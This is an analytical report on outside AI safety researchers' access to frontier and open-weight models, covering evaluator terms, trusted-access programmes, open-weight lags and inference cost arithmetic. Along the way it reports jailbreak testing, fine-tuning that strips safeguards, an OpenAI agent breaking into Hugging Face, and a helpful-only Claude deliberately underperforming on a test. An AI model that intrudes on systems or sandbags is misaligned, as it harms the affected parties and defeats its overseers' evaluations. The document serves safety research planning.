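Labs mostly give these versions to outsiders they have asked to test a particular model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that assessors get public or production-ready models by default, and deeper access when an evaluation requires it. Organisations testing GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks had versions with and without safety measures. A panel of experts tried biological scenarios on helpful-only models, and several organisations could read the full chain of thought. Anthropic also has outside evaluators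 test versions with and without its training against harmful behaviour.

METR seems to have had some of the best access. According to a commenter on Nardo's post, METR has said publicly that OpenAI gave it "railfree" access to GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual safeguards, for an evaluation before release. Nardo points out that permission to study a model may not include permission to use it for METR's own research. If METR had to give up the model when the evaluation ended, the access did not speed up its other work.

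METR also tested Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 before release, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that neither model was close to replacing the company's researchers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a further METR report on the November model. This work and the access to Anthropic's internal systems that METR gained in October put it far ahead of an ordinary nonprofit.

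The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards and the underlying model's hacking ability before the June launch. It had only a brief initial period to test the safeguards, but made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. Neither the institute nor any other tester had found one.

On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes tests of two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, on a simulated company network. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. A doctoral student could pay that but could not get the version of the model that the institute used. The result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, so permission to run the tests was far more valuable than the tokens.

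Less prominent groups used to get some kinds of access by asking. One commenter recalled that in the GPT-4 era OpenAI gave its base model, the version not yet trained to act as an assistant, to outsiders who sent a short message. Few asked, because the base model was much less useful than the finished product. Labs never shared helpful-only models as readily. Another commenter thought outsiders might now need government approval to use any non-public model.

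### The terms that come with special access

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, which can include API credits and never depends on what they find. Assessors give up some independence, because they sign non-disclosure agreements and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications. OpenAI says the review is meant to protect confidential information and check facts. METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after such a review.

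In contract excerpts that OpenAI has released, confidential information includes the output of any model version that the public can't use at the time of publication. A helpful-only version may never be sold publicly, so findings from one would apparently remain confidential until OpenAI approved them. Another excerpt sets a two-year limit on most confidential information. Even so, a group valued for its independence would want to negotiate these terms before starting work.

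It can also be difficult to find out which groups have which kinds of access. The METR employee said METR had made no public statement about its level of access, except for models whose evaluations it had already published. One commenter suggested that a group known to have special access could become a target for hackers and spies, and that other groups might pester the lab for the same access. Nardo found the second reason convincing, because outside access currently depends on the labs' goodwill and should cause them as little trouble as possible.

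Another commenter objected that labs can easily turn down such requests, and that safety groups shouldn't make the labs' arguments for them. This seems right for access to models without the limits on AI development, where security is less of a concern than for hacking or biology. If evaluators don't disclose what access they lack, funders and policymakers can't tell whether a reassuring evaluation tested the model or only its public version. The METR employee did say that METR always reports which version it tested.

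### Functions that labs remove from the API

A group can also lose the ability to run an experiment on a model it can still buy. On 1 September, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the reasoning Claude had already written. Companies had been using such edits to extract Claude's reasoning and train their own models on it. Anthropic expected the change to affect the custom software of only a small number of customers.

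Some safety experiments depend on this kind of editing. Suppose an agent reads a company's accounts, reasons that they show fraud, and decides to report the company. To test whether the written reasoning drives the decision, a researcher can replace the accounts with innocent ones, keep the reasoning about fraud, and see whether the model still reports the company. If it doesn't, the reasoning probably mattered less than it seemed to.

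More tokens can't replace this test. If the researcher starts again with the innocent accounts, Claude will write new reasoning to match them, which removes the mismatch the experiment depends on.

Anthropic let existing accounts keep the function for the time being, but planned to apply the change to all users with future models. Fable 5.2 came out in November, so a group studying the newest model has presumably lost the function, regardless of when it opened its account. The group could still run the experiment on an open-weight model, but the result might not hold for Claude.

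Data retention rules can also hinder outside evaluators. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all customer inputs and outputs to be kept for 30 days. It promised not to train on the data and to log any staff access. An evaluator with secret test questions might still prefer that the lab keep no copy. OpenAI has offered some assessors zero retention for this sort of work, and in September Anthropic began to allow it for eligible customers.

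One commenter on Nardo's post expects labs to become more willing to open up access to functions such as fine-tuning. The commenter argues that as models become more capable, labs will want protection against their own employees, so they will have to build interfaces that are safe even when a hostile person uses them. Labs could then let outsiders use the same interfaces with little extra work. The September change went in the opposite direction, which suggests that fear of distillation is the stronger influence for now.

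### How long labs use a model before selling it

Anthropic described "extensive internal use during the pre-release period" for Mythos 5, including translating safety evaluation prompts and strengthening the software for an evaluation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says engineers used Fable 5.2 before its release for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

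Labs rarely publish the date staff first get a model, but some of the delays can be estimated from other dates.

| Model | Earlier date | Public release | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Mythos-class model | Partners got Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Fable 5 on 9 June | Under three months after partners |
| Fable 5.1 | Training data run to June 2026 | 1 September | At most about three months |
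| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI was restricting internal use by 7 August | On sale by late September | Probably one to two months or more |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gives the first of these figures. That figure understates the full delay, because Anthropic's staff must have had the model before its partners did. The estimate for Fable 5.1 is an upper limit on the delay for the finished model, because Anthropic couldn't have completed it before its latest training data existed, though staff could have been using unfinished versions earlier.

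Nardo guessed that public models would lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. Evidence from 2026 suggests a lag closer to one to three months for models that labs did release, though the dates are too rough to rule out a longer one.

Nardo also expects the lag to grow as governments become more involved and models need more vetting. Anthropic has since promised designated government partners expanded early access to major new models so that they can test them before broad release. That should help government institutes, but other outside groups may have to wait longer if the testing delays releases.

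### Models that labs may never sell

A lag in access ends when the lab releases the model, but a lab can also announce a model without putting it on general sale, as Google did when it decided in September to withhold Gemini 4 Argon. Nardo gave perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation on general sale. Since then, Anthropic has released two stronger versions of Fable, and OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, so that outcome looks less likely than it did during the June shutdown.

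One commenter suggested that a lab could keep its largest new model for itself and sell smaller ones that it has improved with further training and distillation. Customers would see better models at lower prices every few months, so they would have no reason to think they were falling behind. The access gap could then widen even as inference became cheaper.

Working at a lab may not guarantee access either. Another commenter thought the leading company might restrict its best model to an ever smaller group of staff, perhaps in secret. Its safety researchers could then be in much the same position as outsiders.

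### Trusted access leaves out AI safety research

Anthropic runs two trusted-access programmes for its most capable models. The Cyber Verification Program relaxes cybersecurity safeguards for vetted security teams, and the Life Sciences Verification Program relaxes biology safeguards for vetted researchers. OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

AI safety research appears to have no equivalent as of early December 2026. The commenter who listed the cybersecurity programmes in mid-2026 didn't recall any that reduced the limits on AI development. Anthropic still offered Mythos 5.2 only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists after expanding both programmes in November. Individual safety groups may have private arrangements.

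| Version | Who can use it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Any customer | All in place |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, cyber programme | Vetted security teams | Relaxed for cybersecurity |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, life sciences programme | Vetted life scientists | Relaxed for biology |
| Helpful-only versions | Lab staff and selected outside testers | Removed |

The price is not what keeps safety groups out, since Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token as Fable 5.2.

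The cybersecurity programme may suit some safety researchers, such as a control team that needs a model to attack a simulated network. By November it covered Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as the Mythos models. But Anthropic designed it for defensive security work, so a team studying how an AI might sabotage its own developers might not qualify. Even if Anthropic accepted the team, the model would still refuse requests it was trained to refuse.

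A group that runs into the limits on AI development has no programme to apply to. Lambert argued in June that Anthropic should have created one for academics and nonprofits from the start, with identity checks to keep competitors out. This would be harder to run than the existing programmes, because someone who knows how to make a model safer often also knows how to make it more capable. But helpful and harmful work also overlap in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic decided that vetting could manage the overlap there.

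## When open-weight models can replace a lab's models

Open-weight models are now good enough for much of the routine work of automated research, such as writing experiment code. On general tests, the best of them trails the best public models by about three months, though the lag is longer on some harder tasks. Open-weight models are often better than anything a lab sells for studying how language models work, because researchers can inspect and change them. But researchers can't use them to settle questions about a particular lab's model or its safeguards.

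### How far behind they are

The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the day a publicly sold proprietary model first matched its score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368.

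The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a launch-day figure makes the lag look shorter than it usually is.

Epoch AI avoided this problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open-weight model as level with the leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, or six when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score.

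Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. Labs also don't always release their best models. If lab staff get a model one to three months before customers do, a group using Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December was roughly four to six months behind lab staff.

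Other estimates cover particular kinds of work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in July, and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran a broader set of benchmarks in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results, one on hacking and one on a visual test using photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

| Test | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Raschka |
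| General index, 3 December | Amazon Ergo, the best American model | 6 months | Raschka |
| General index, January to May | Best available each day | 4 to 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Broad benchmarks, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Short hacking tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long hacking tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
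| Furniture assembly, September | Open-weight models generally | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

Three months is therefore the best case. Six is a safer assumption for a group planning difficult or unusual work.

It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that it grows when a lab makes an advance and shrinks as others work out how to copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open-weight models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. But three eras are very few data points, and a new release can undo months of catching up. On 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December, after Fable 5.2 came out, it was 11 to 12 points behind the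 top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

### Long tasks and research work

Research agents work for hours at a time, so their performance on long tasks matters more than their ability to answer hard questions. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a model from February on short tasks, but on long tasks it matched only one from the previous November.

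Open-weight models have improved quickly at this kind of work. 吕 (2026) reports in *头部厂商密集更新开源模型，押注下一场AI角力赛道* that DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of coding agents, rose from 12.8 in the preview to 62.7 in the final August version. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag predates that improvement.

By October, the best open-weight model was competitive on at least one agent benchmark. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

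There is less evidence on research itself, and most of it comes from developers' demonstrations. In one of Moonshot's internal tests, Kimi had to train a simulated human body to walk. When changing the reward failed to improve the arm movements, Kimi ran separate experiments on the simulator's behavior instead. The simulated body eventually walked for 11.2 seconds. Alibaba's Qwen team similarly showed Qwen3.8-Max reproducing and improving research papers. These examples show what the models can do when they succeed, but a group also needs to know how often they fail.

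Independent measurement is getting harder for all models, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on METR's evaluations. A group would learn more by giving Kimi and a Claude model ten tasks from its own past projects.

Such a trial should measure how well the model copes with long sessions. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, says that users of open-weight models have to reset an agent's context more often than with Claude or Codex, and that the models are far behind on a few unusual benchmarks. Research often involves unusual problems, so an open-weight agent may need more supervision than its scores suggest. At $150 an hour for a researcher's time, ten extra minutes of supervision cost $25, which is more than many agent runs cost in inference.

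Anthropic's best public model, Fable, has safeguards that pass many hacking requests to an Opus model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) found that Kimi matched the June version of Mythos on three new simulated networks. A control researcher without trusted access may therefore get more hacking ability by downloading Kimi than by using Fable.

An open-weight model has already replaced closed tools in an emergency. In July, Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open-weight models, was investigating a break-in by an OpenAI agent when some closed tools refused to help with the forensic work. According to 字母榜 (2026), in *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？*, the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, analysed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions and contained the intrusion.

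### What one workload costs

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so hosting companies compete to sell access to it. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July, several American hosts, including Fireworks and Together, offered the model immediately. A group can therefore use a Chinese model without sending its data to a Chinese company.

In the 100-step alignment experiment from the comparison of Fable prices, an agent rereads 19.8 million tokens from the cache, stores 400,000 there and generates 100,000. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens for input and $10 for output. TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) lists cache prices of $0.20 per million tokens to read and $2 to write.

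| Model | Cache reads | Cache writes | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $3.96 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $11.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $3.96 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $7.96 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3.96 | $0.80 | $1.00 | $5.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, June prices | $0.57 | $0.06 | $0.03 | $0.66 |

The Opus figure assumes that Anthropic applies its usual 25% surcharge for writing to the cache.

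Kimi's input and output prices are half those of Opus 5.5, but the whole job costs only 28% less because most of the bill is cache reads, which are priced the same for both models. The saving would disappear if Kimi used 39% more tokens than Opus for the same work, which is quite possible. In *刚刚OpenRouter发布2026最值得关注的“开源F4”*, a Chinese guide to open-weight models, AI寒武纪 (2026) warns that GLM-5.2 can be expensive to run despite its low price per token because it reasons at such length.

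Willison points out that Kimi also costs the same per token as OpenAI's mid-tier GPT-6.1 Sol. The large savings come from smaller models. DeepSeek V4 Flash would do the job for about a ninth of Kimi's price, or a little over a fifth at Western hosts, which charged roughly double DeepSeek's own rate in June. According to AI寒武纪's guide, Flash handles technical work well but needs very specific instructions, so it is a reasonable choice for grading thousands of answers against a fixed standard but probably a poor one for deciding which experiment to run next.

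### When renting chips is cheaper

A group can also rent chips and run the model itself. Moonshot AI's download page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 8-bit precision. Each parameter takes one byte, so the weights alone need 2.8 terabytes of memory. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so the practical minimum is three servers with eight chips each. At the illustrative $4 per chip-hour used earlier, that costs $96 an hour, or about $69,000 a month.

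The group pays this rent whether or not the chips are busy. If *H* is the hourly rent, *K* the number of workloads the chips can finish in an hour at full capacity, and *u* the share of that capacity the group uses, then:

cost per workload = *H* / (*K* × *u*)

To match a hosted price of *B* per workload, the group needs a utilisation of *H* / (*K* × *B*). Suppose the 24 chips can finish 50 of these workloads an hour. That number is a guess, and a group would have to measure its own.

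| Workloads an hour | Utilisation | Cost per workload | Comparable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | $19.20 | More than any model in the previous table |
| 8 | 16% | $12.00 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 12 | 24% | $8.00 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 17 | 34% | $5.65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, hosted by Moonshot |
| 50 | 100% | $1.92 | A third of the hosted Kimi price |

Self-hosting becomes cheaper than paying the hosted price at about 17 workloads an hour, or 400 a day. If the chips could finish only 25 an hour, the group would have to keep them busy about two-thirds of the time to break even. If they could finish fewer than 17, self-hosting would cost more at these prices even if the chips were always busy.

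Few outside groups would reach 17 workloads an hour with research agents alone. Chen and colleagues' agents each used about $4 of inference an hour on Opus 4.8. This workload would cost about $15 on that model, so it would take around 60 such agents to reach that volume. A group running five agents would pay $96 an hour in rent for work that costs about $8 an hour on Moonshot's service.

Utilisation only matters during the hours a group rents the chips, though. A group running a large evaluation can send thousands of prompts at once, keep the chips busy for an afternoon and then stop renting them. Self-hosting suits that job much better than it suits an agent that spends most of its time waiting for training runs. Someone also has to set up and maintain the servers, which would add $2,400 if it took two days of a researcher's time at $150 an hour.

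### Studying a model from the inside

The price per token may not matter much to a group that studies models. Most hosts sell only a model's output, so researchers who want to read or alter its internal activity usually have to run the model themselves. This is cheap for small models like the ones Chen and colleagues retrained, which fitted on a single chip. Running Kimi would take at least 24 chips, and retraining all of it would take several times as much memory.

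A downloaded model also stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it was excessively sycophantic, and anyone studying that version through the API lost access to it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. This permanence is an advantage for a researcher who wants others to be able to repeat an experiment in three years, although the paper sees it as a safety problem because nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model.

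Hosted open-weight models can still be withdrawn. Moonshot plans to retire its K2 models from its own service by the end of December. Groups that rely on its API will then have to find another host or change models, unless they have saved the weights and can keep using the models that way. A copy of the weights is therefore worth keeping for any model used in a published result.

Owning a copy of a model's weights also removes rate limits and the need for a lab's permission. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic's classifiers would probably have interrupted an ordinary customer who tried this with Fable.

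### Side effects of removing refusals

Open-weight models also refuse some requests, but outside groups can make or download "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse, without asking a lab. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Removing refusals may also change behaviour that a group wants to measure.

One downloadable helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B shows how large these changes can be. When asked a standard set of eight questions, it often suggested dangerous or criminal actions and sometimes invented instructions to ignore human laws. It also tended to agree with users who described delusions. It followed other instructions, but when told to refuse harmful requests, it still helped with them.

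Retraining alone doesn't seem to cause misalignment. Researchers trained some models to comply with harmful requests and others on a similar amount of harmless data. The models trained to comply often became misaligned in other ways, while those trained on harmless data showed no serious misalignment.

Removing a model's refusals can also change its political answers. Qwen models avoid topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. On a set of questions about such topics, the standard Qwen3.5-35B gave answers favourable to the party 72.5% of the time and refused or evaded many of the others. A version with its refusals removed gave favourable answers 96.5% of the time, having stopped refusing without becoming more candid. A group studying persuasion or misinformation could easily mistake this bias for a general property of helpful-only models.

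Labs' own helpful-only models also have faults. Anthropic's helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests. Its helpful-only Opus 4.5 was much more likely than the normal version to do badly on purpose in an arithmetic test when doing well would conflict with a goal it had been given. More careful training reduced most of the side effects in experimental models, but one version of it made deliberate underperformance more common.

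How much the side effects of modifying a model matter depends on what the group is measuring. If the group is testing whether a model can write a working exploit, a success still counts even if the modification changed the model in other ways. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have underperformed on purpose. For measuring how often a model deceives people, the modified version may give a badly wrong estimate. If it lies in 15% of conversations and the original lies in 5%, for example, testing only the modified version would give a rate three times too high.

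A group can check for this by running the original model wherever it agrees to take part, and a copy retrained on the same amount of harmless data. In an automated audit, it is probably safer to use a helpful-only model as the auditor but not as the judge, since a model that agrees with delusional users may judge too leniently.

### Findings that need the lab's own model

Results from an open-weight model may not hold for a lab's model, as Anthropic found when it tried its weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4. The lab's model may be much larger, and the lab may have used unpublished training methods.

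A finding is more convincing if it holds across several open-weight families. If a method works on models from Alibaba, Google and Meta, it probably doesn't depend on one company's training recipe. But the families may not be fully independent. OpenAI and Anthropic have told American policymakers that Chinese companies train models on the output of American ones. If that is right, several families could share a quirk because they learned it from the same source. Training on that output might also make results more likely to carry over to the American models, though this would need testing.

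Safeguards are an even clearer limit on replacing a lab's models with open-weight ones, because refusal training is the only safeguard built into a model's weights. A developer can publish a classifier alongside an open-weight model, but users can switch it off, as Casper and colleagues point out. Experiments on Kimi therefore can't show how often Fable's classifiers block harmless research or miss a real attack.

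Published scores don't show what customers get either. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* points out that Fable's launch benchmarks may overstate the performance available to the public. To measure the effect of the safeguards, a group has to buy tokens and test the deployed product, then repeat the test whenever Anthropic changes the classifiers, as it did several times in 2026.

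### Dependence on Chinese developers

Excluding Chinese models would nearly double the lag. On 3 December, Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for Kimi. Ergo is still useful, with the same score as Fable 5. Its weights came out only on 1 December, so a group using only American models would have been further behind before then.

New American export rules may slow Chinese model releases. Chinese labs have been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which spares them from importing the chips. Since 19 November, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a US licence for advanced AI chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The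 Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad.

If each release starts two months behind the frontier and releases come six months apart, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next release and averages five. With a year between releases, it grows to 14 months and averages eight. This assumes that no other developer fills the gap, which is pessimistic because DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi all released strong models in 2026. But the rule covers Chinese companies generally, so it could slow several of them at once. It could also leave Moonshot with too few chips to release models only two months behind the frontier.

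*Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes an October proposal from China's commerce ministry that would require companies to get government approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad. Open-source technology would get automatic approval, so Brand and Lambert think the alarm was overblown. The proposal would still give the government a way to stop open-source releases later.

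American restrictions on using Chinese models are a separate risk. The Department of Homeland Security has barred DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement, and it isn't clear whether the order covers models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's. Nonprofits and universities can still use these models, but a government institute should check whether the order applies before building its tools on one.

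Broader limits on open-weight models are also possible. In July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quoted Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, who took the labs' lobbying in Washington against open-weight models as a sign that they saw a serious competitor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to such criticism by saying the company had never called for a general ban, but he wants safety tests for all powerful models, limits on chip exports to China and action against large-scale distillation.

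None of these measures would erase weights that a group has already downloaded. They would mainly affect how quickly better models arrive and who may legally use them. A year without new releases would hardly affect a project that retrains a 7-billion-parameter model, but a group that relies on Kimi to keep up with lab staff would fall further behind every month.

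## Calculating whether a price fall narrows or widens the gap

When inference gets cheaper by the same proportion for a lab and an outside group, and both keep their budgets, the ratio of their outputs usually stays the same. Cheaper inference narrows the gap mainly when it lets a group finish a project it couldn't afford before, or when the lab already has more tokens than it can use well. Both happen in safety research. But labs' compute budgets are growing several-fold a year, and a fixed delay in getting new models will put outside groups further behind if progress speeds up. The gap therefore seems more likely to widen than to narrow, even as outside groups get more done.

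### Four ratios

The model below is an original simplification, and nobody has tested it against data. It compares the useful work an outside group gets from its agents with the work a lab's safety researchers get from theirs, as the product of four ratios:

outside work / lab work = (B₁ / B₂) × (c₂ / c₁) × (U₁ / U₂) × (S₁ / S₂)

Subscript 1 refers to the outside group and subscript 2 to the lab. B is the inference budget, c is the cost per token, U is the useful work per token from the best model available, and S is the share of research tasks that the model and its safeguards permit. The cost ratio is inverted because a given budget buys fewer tokens when each token costs more.

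Suppose an outside group spends $20 a day per researcher, compared with about $180 at running cost for OpenAI's median researcher. The budget ratio is 1/9, and at a 70% compute margin the cost ratio is 0.3. Suppose also that the group's model is two-thirds as useful as the lab's and that safeguards block a tenth of its tasks. Multiplying the four ratios gives 0.02, so each outside researcher gets 2% as much work from agents as the lab researcher. The table shows the result if the group matched the lab on one ratio and the others stayed the same.

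| Ratio matched | Starting value | Outside work as a share of the lab's |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.11 | 18% |
| Cost per token | 0.30 | 6.7% |
| Usefulness of the model | 0.67 | 3% |
| Permitted tasks | 0.90 | 2.2% |

Budget matters most with these numbers, except for a control team whose model refuses 19 tasks out of 20. Permission to do the refused tasks would multiply that team's work by 20, more than any other change in the table.

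In the formula, a price cut changes only the cost ratio. If the lab's costs and list prices both fall tenfold, the ratio stays at 0.3. If its costs fall tenfold but its list prices fall only fivefold, the ratio drops to 0.15. That halves the group's output relative to the lab's, even though the group can buy five times as many tokens.

Multiplying the ratios treats them as independent, which they aren't. A group that switches to an open-weight model may gain on cost and permissions but lose on usefulness. The formula also assumes that twice as many tokens produce twice as much work. If they don't, the same price cut for labs and outside groups can change the gap between them.

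### When an equal price cut changes the ratio

A half-finished project often produces nothing useful. Suppose a project needs $10,000 of inference, an outside group has $1,000 and a lab has $1 million. The lab can do the project 100 times, perhaps on 100 different behaviours, and the group can't do it at all. After a tenfold price fall, the group can do it once and the lab 1,000 times. The ratio of lab projects to outside projects falls from infinity to 1,000, but the difference grows from 100 projects to 999.

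Whether that narrows the gap depends on what the first project is worth. If the group wants to check a published safety method independently, its first check is probably worth far more than the lab's thousandth project, but one project does little to help it keep up with the lab's output.

Cheaper tokens will get fewer groups over this threshold than the example suggests, because real projects also need staff and chips. In the earlier estimate for one alignment failure, inference accounted for $4,320 of the project's $20,400 cost. A tenfold fall in inference prices would cut the total only to about $16,500, so a group with $15,000 still couldn't afford it.

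By the same arithmetic, a price fall shrinks the lab's price advantage. If inference became ten times cheaper for both, a lab with a 70% margin would pay only 2% less than the outside group for the whole project, instead of 15% less.

Saturation narrows the gap in a different way. Suppose the output from working on one problem is N / (N + 10), where N is the number of tokens in arbitrary units. Output approaches a maximum of 1 as N grows. The lab always has 100 times as many tokens as the group, and the price falls tenfold from each row of the table to the next.

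| Group's tokens | Lab's tokens | Group's output | Lab's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 2 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.1 |

While both sides have few tokens, output rises almost in proportion to tokens, so the lab keeps nearly all of its lead as prices fall. The ratio of the lab's output to outside groups' output drops sharply only after the lab runs out of useful work for additional tokens.

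Diminishing returns alone don't narrow the gap. If output follows a power law, such as the square root of the number of tokens, an outside group with 1 token and a lab with 100 produce outputs of 1 and 10. With ten times as many tokens each, they produce 3.2 and 31.6. The ratio is still 10, and the difference has grown from 9 to 28. A funder who hopes cheaper tokens will let outsiders catch up is therefore assuming that output has a ceiling.

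Some evidence suggests that progress on a single problem levels off. Chen and colleagues' agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, so a group that could afford only that quarter would lose fairly little. But a lab with tokens to spare can move on to one of alignment's many other problems. The leveling off therefore probably narrows the gap in how well each side solves a given problem, but not the gap in how many problems each side solves.

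### Labs' budgets are growing too

The calculation so far holds both sides' budgets fixed, but labs don't seem to keep theirs fixed. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described the pattern as a Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total spending rises.

Let e be the percentage by which a buyer's token use rises when the price falls by 1%. Token use is proportional to p^(−e), where p is the price, and spending is proportional to p^(1−e). A nonprofit with a fixed grant has an e of 1 because its spending doesn't change with the price. If a lab's e is 1.5, it uses 32 times as many tokens after a tenfold price fall, while the nonprofit uses 10 times as many. The ratio of the lab's token use to the nonprofit's therefore rises by a factor of 3.2.

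Nobody has published an estimate of e for a lab, but labs' spending has clearly grown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Each dollar may also have bought more agent work, since the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

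Cheaper tokens probably caused only part of this growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe an economic feedback loop in which better models raise a company's revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute produces better models. They consider it self-evident that this already happens within AI companies. An outside group has no such loop, because a foundation doesn't automatically increase a grant when the grantee's tools improve.

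Outside budgets would have to grow at the labs' rate to keep the ratio steady. The group spending $20 a day per researcher, or $5,000 a year, would need $15,000 to $20,000 per researcher next year and $45,000 to $80,000 the year after. For comparison, the number of people in technical AI safety work doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing about 26% a year. If outside groups' inference budgets grew at that rate, the budget ratio would shrink by a factor of 2.4 to 3.2 every year. Headcount is a poor guide to token budgets, though, and a group that currently spends very little could easily triple its spending for a year or two.

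The labs' totals also cover all their other work, including serving customers and training new models. If safety teams' share is shrinking, their budgets are growing more slowly than the totals, and the gap in safety research could even narrow because the labs are neglecting that research.

*Model access for third-parties* suggests that philanthropists who expect to spend most of their money on compute could keep up by investing in compute, or in assets that rise and fall with its price. Their funds would then grow when chips become scarce and tokens expensive, which is the situation that worries them most.

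### What limits the research when tokens are cheap

Cunningham and colleagues treat human labour, compute for experiments and compute for inference as separate inputs to AI research, any of which can become a bottleneck. If inference grows much faster than human labour, each extra unit of inference is worth less. Their model is of research that makes AI more capable, but the same reasoning applies to safety research.

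One of their examples leads to a useful formula. When a result depends on two processes whose costs add up, improving only one of them helps less and less. If H is the amount of agent work that a group's people can direct and check, and N is the amount its tokens can buy, then:

output = H × N / (H + N)

With H fixed at 10, this is the saturation curve from the table, multiplied by 10. But labs and outside groups don't have the same H. Suppose an outside group has an H of 10 and a lab has 100, and they start with 1 and 100 units of tokens. The lab produces 55 times as much as the outside group. After a tenfold price fall, it produces 18 times as much, and after a hundredfold fall, 11 times. However cheap tokens become, the ratio never falls below 10, the ratio of their staff capacity.

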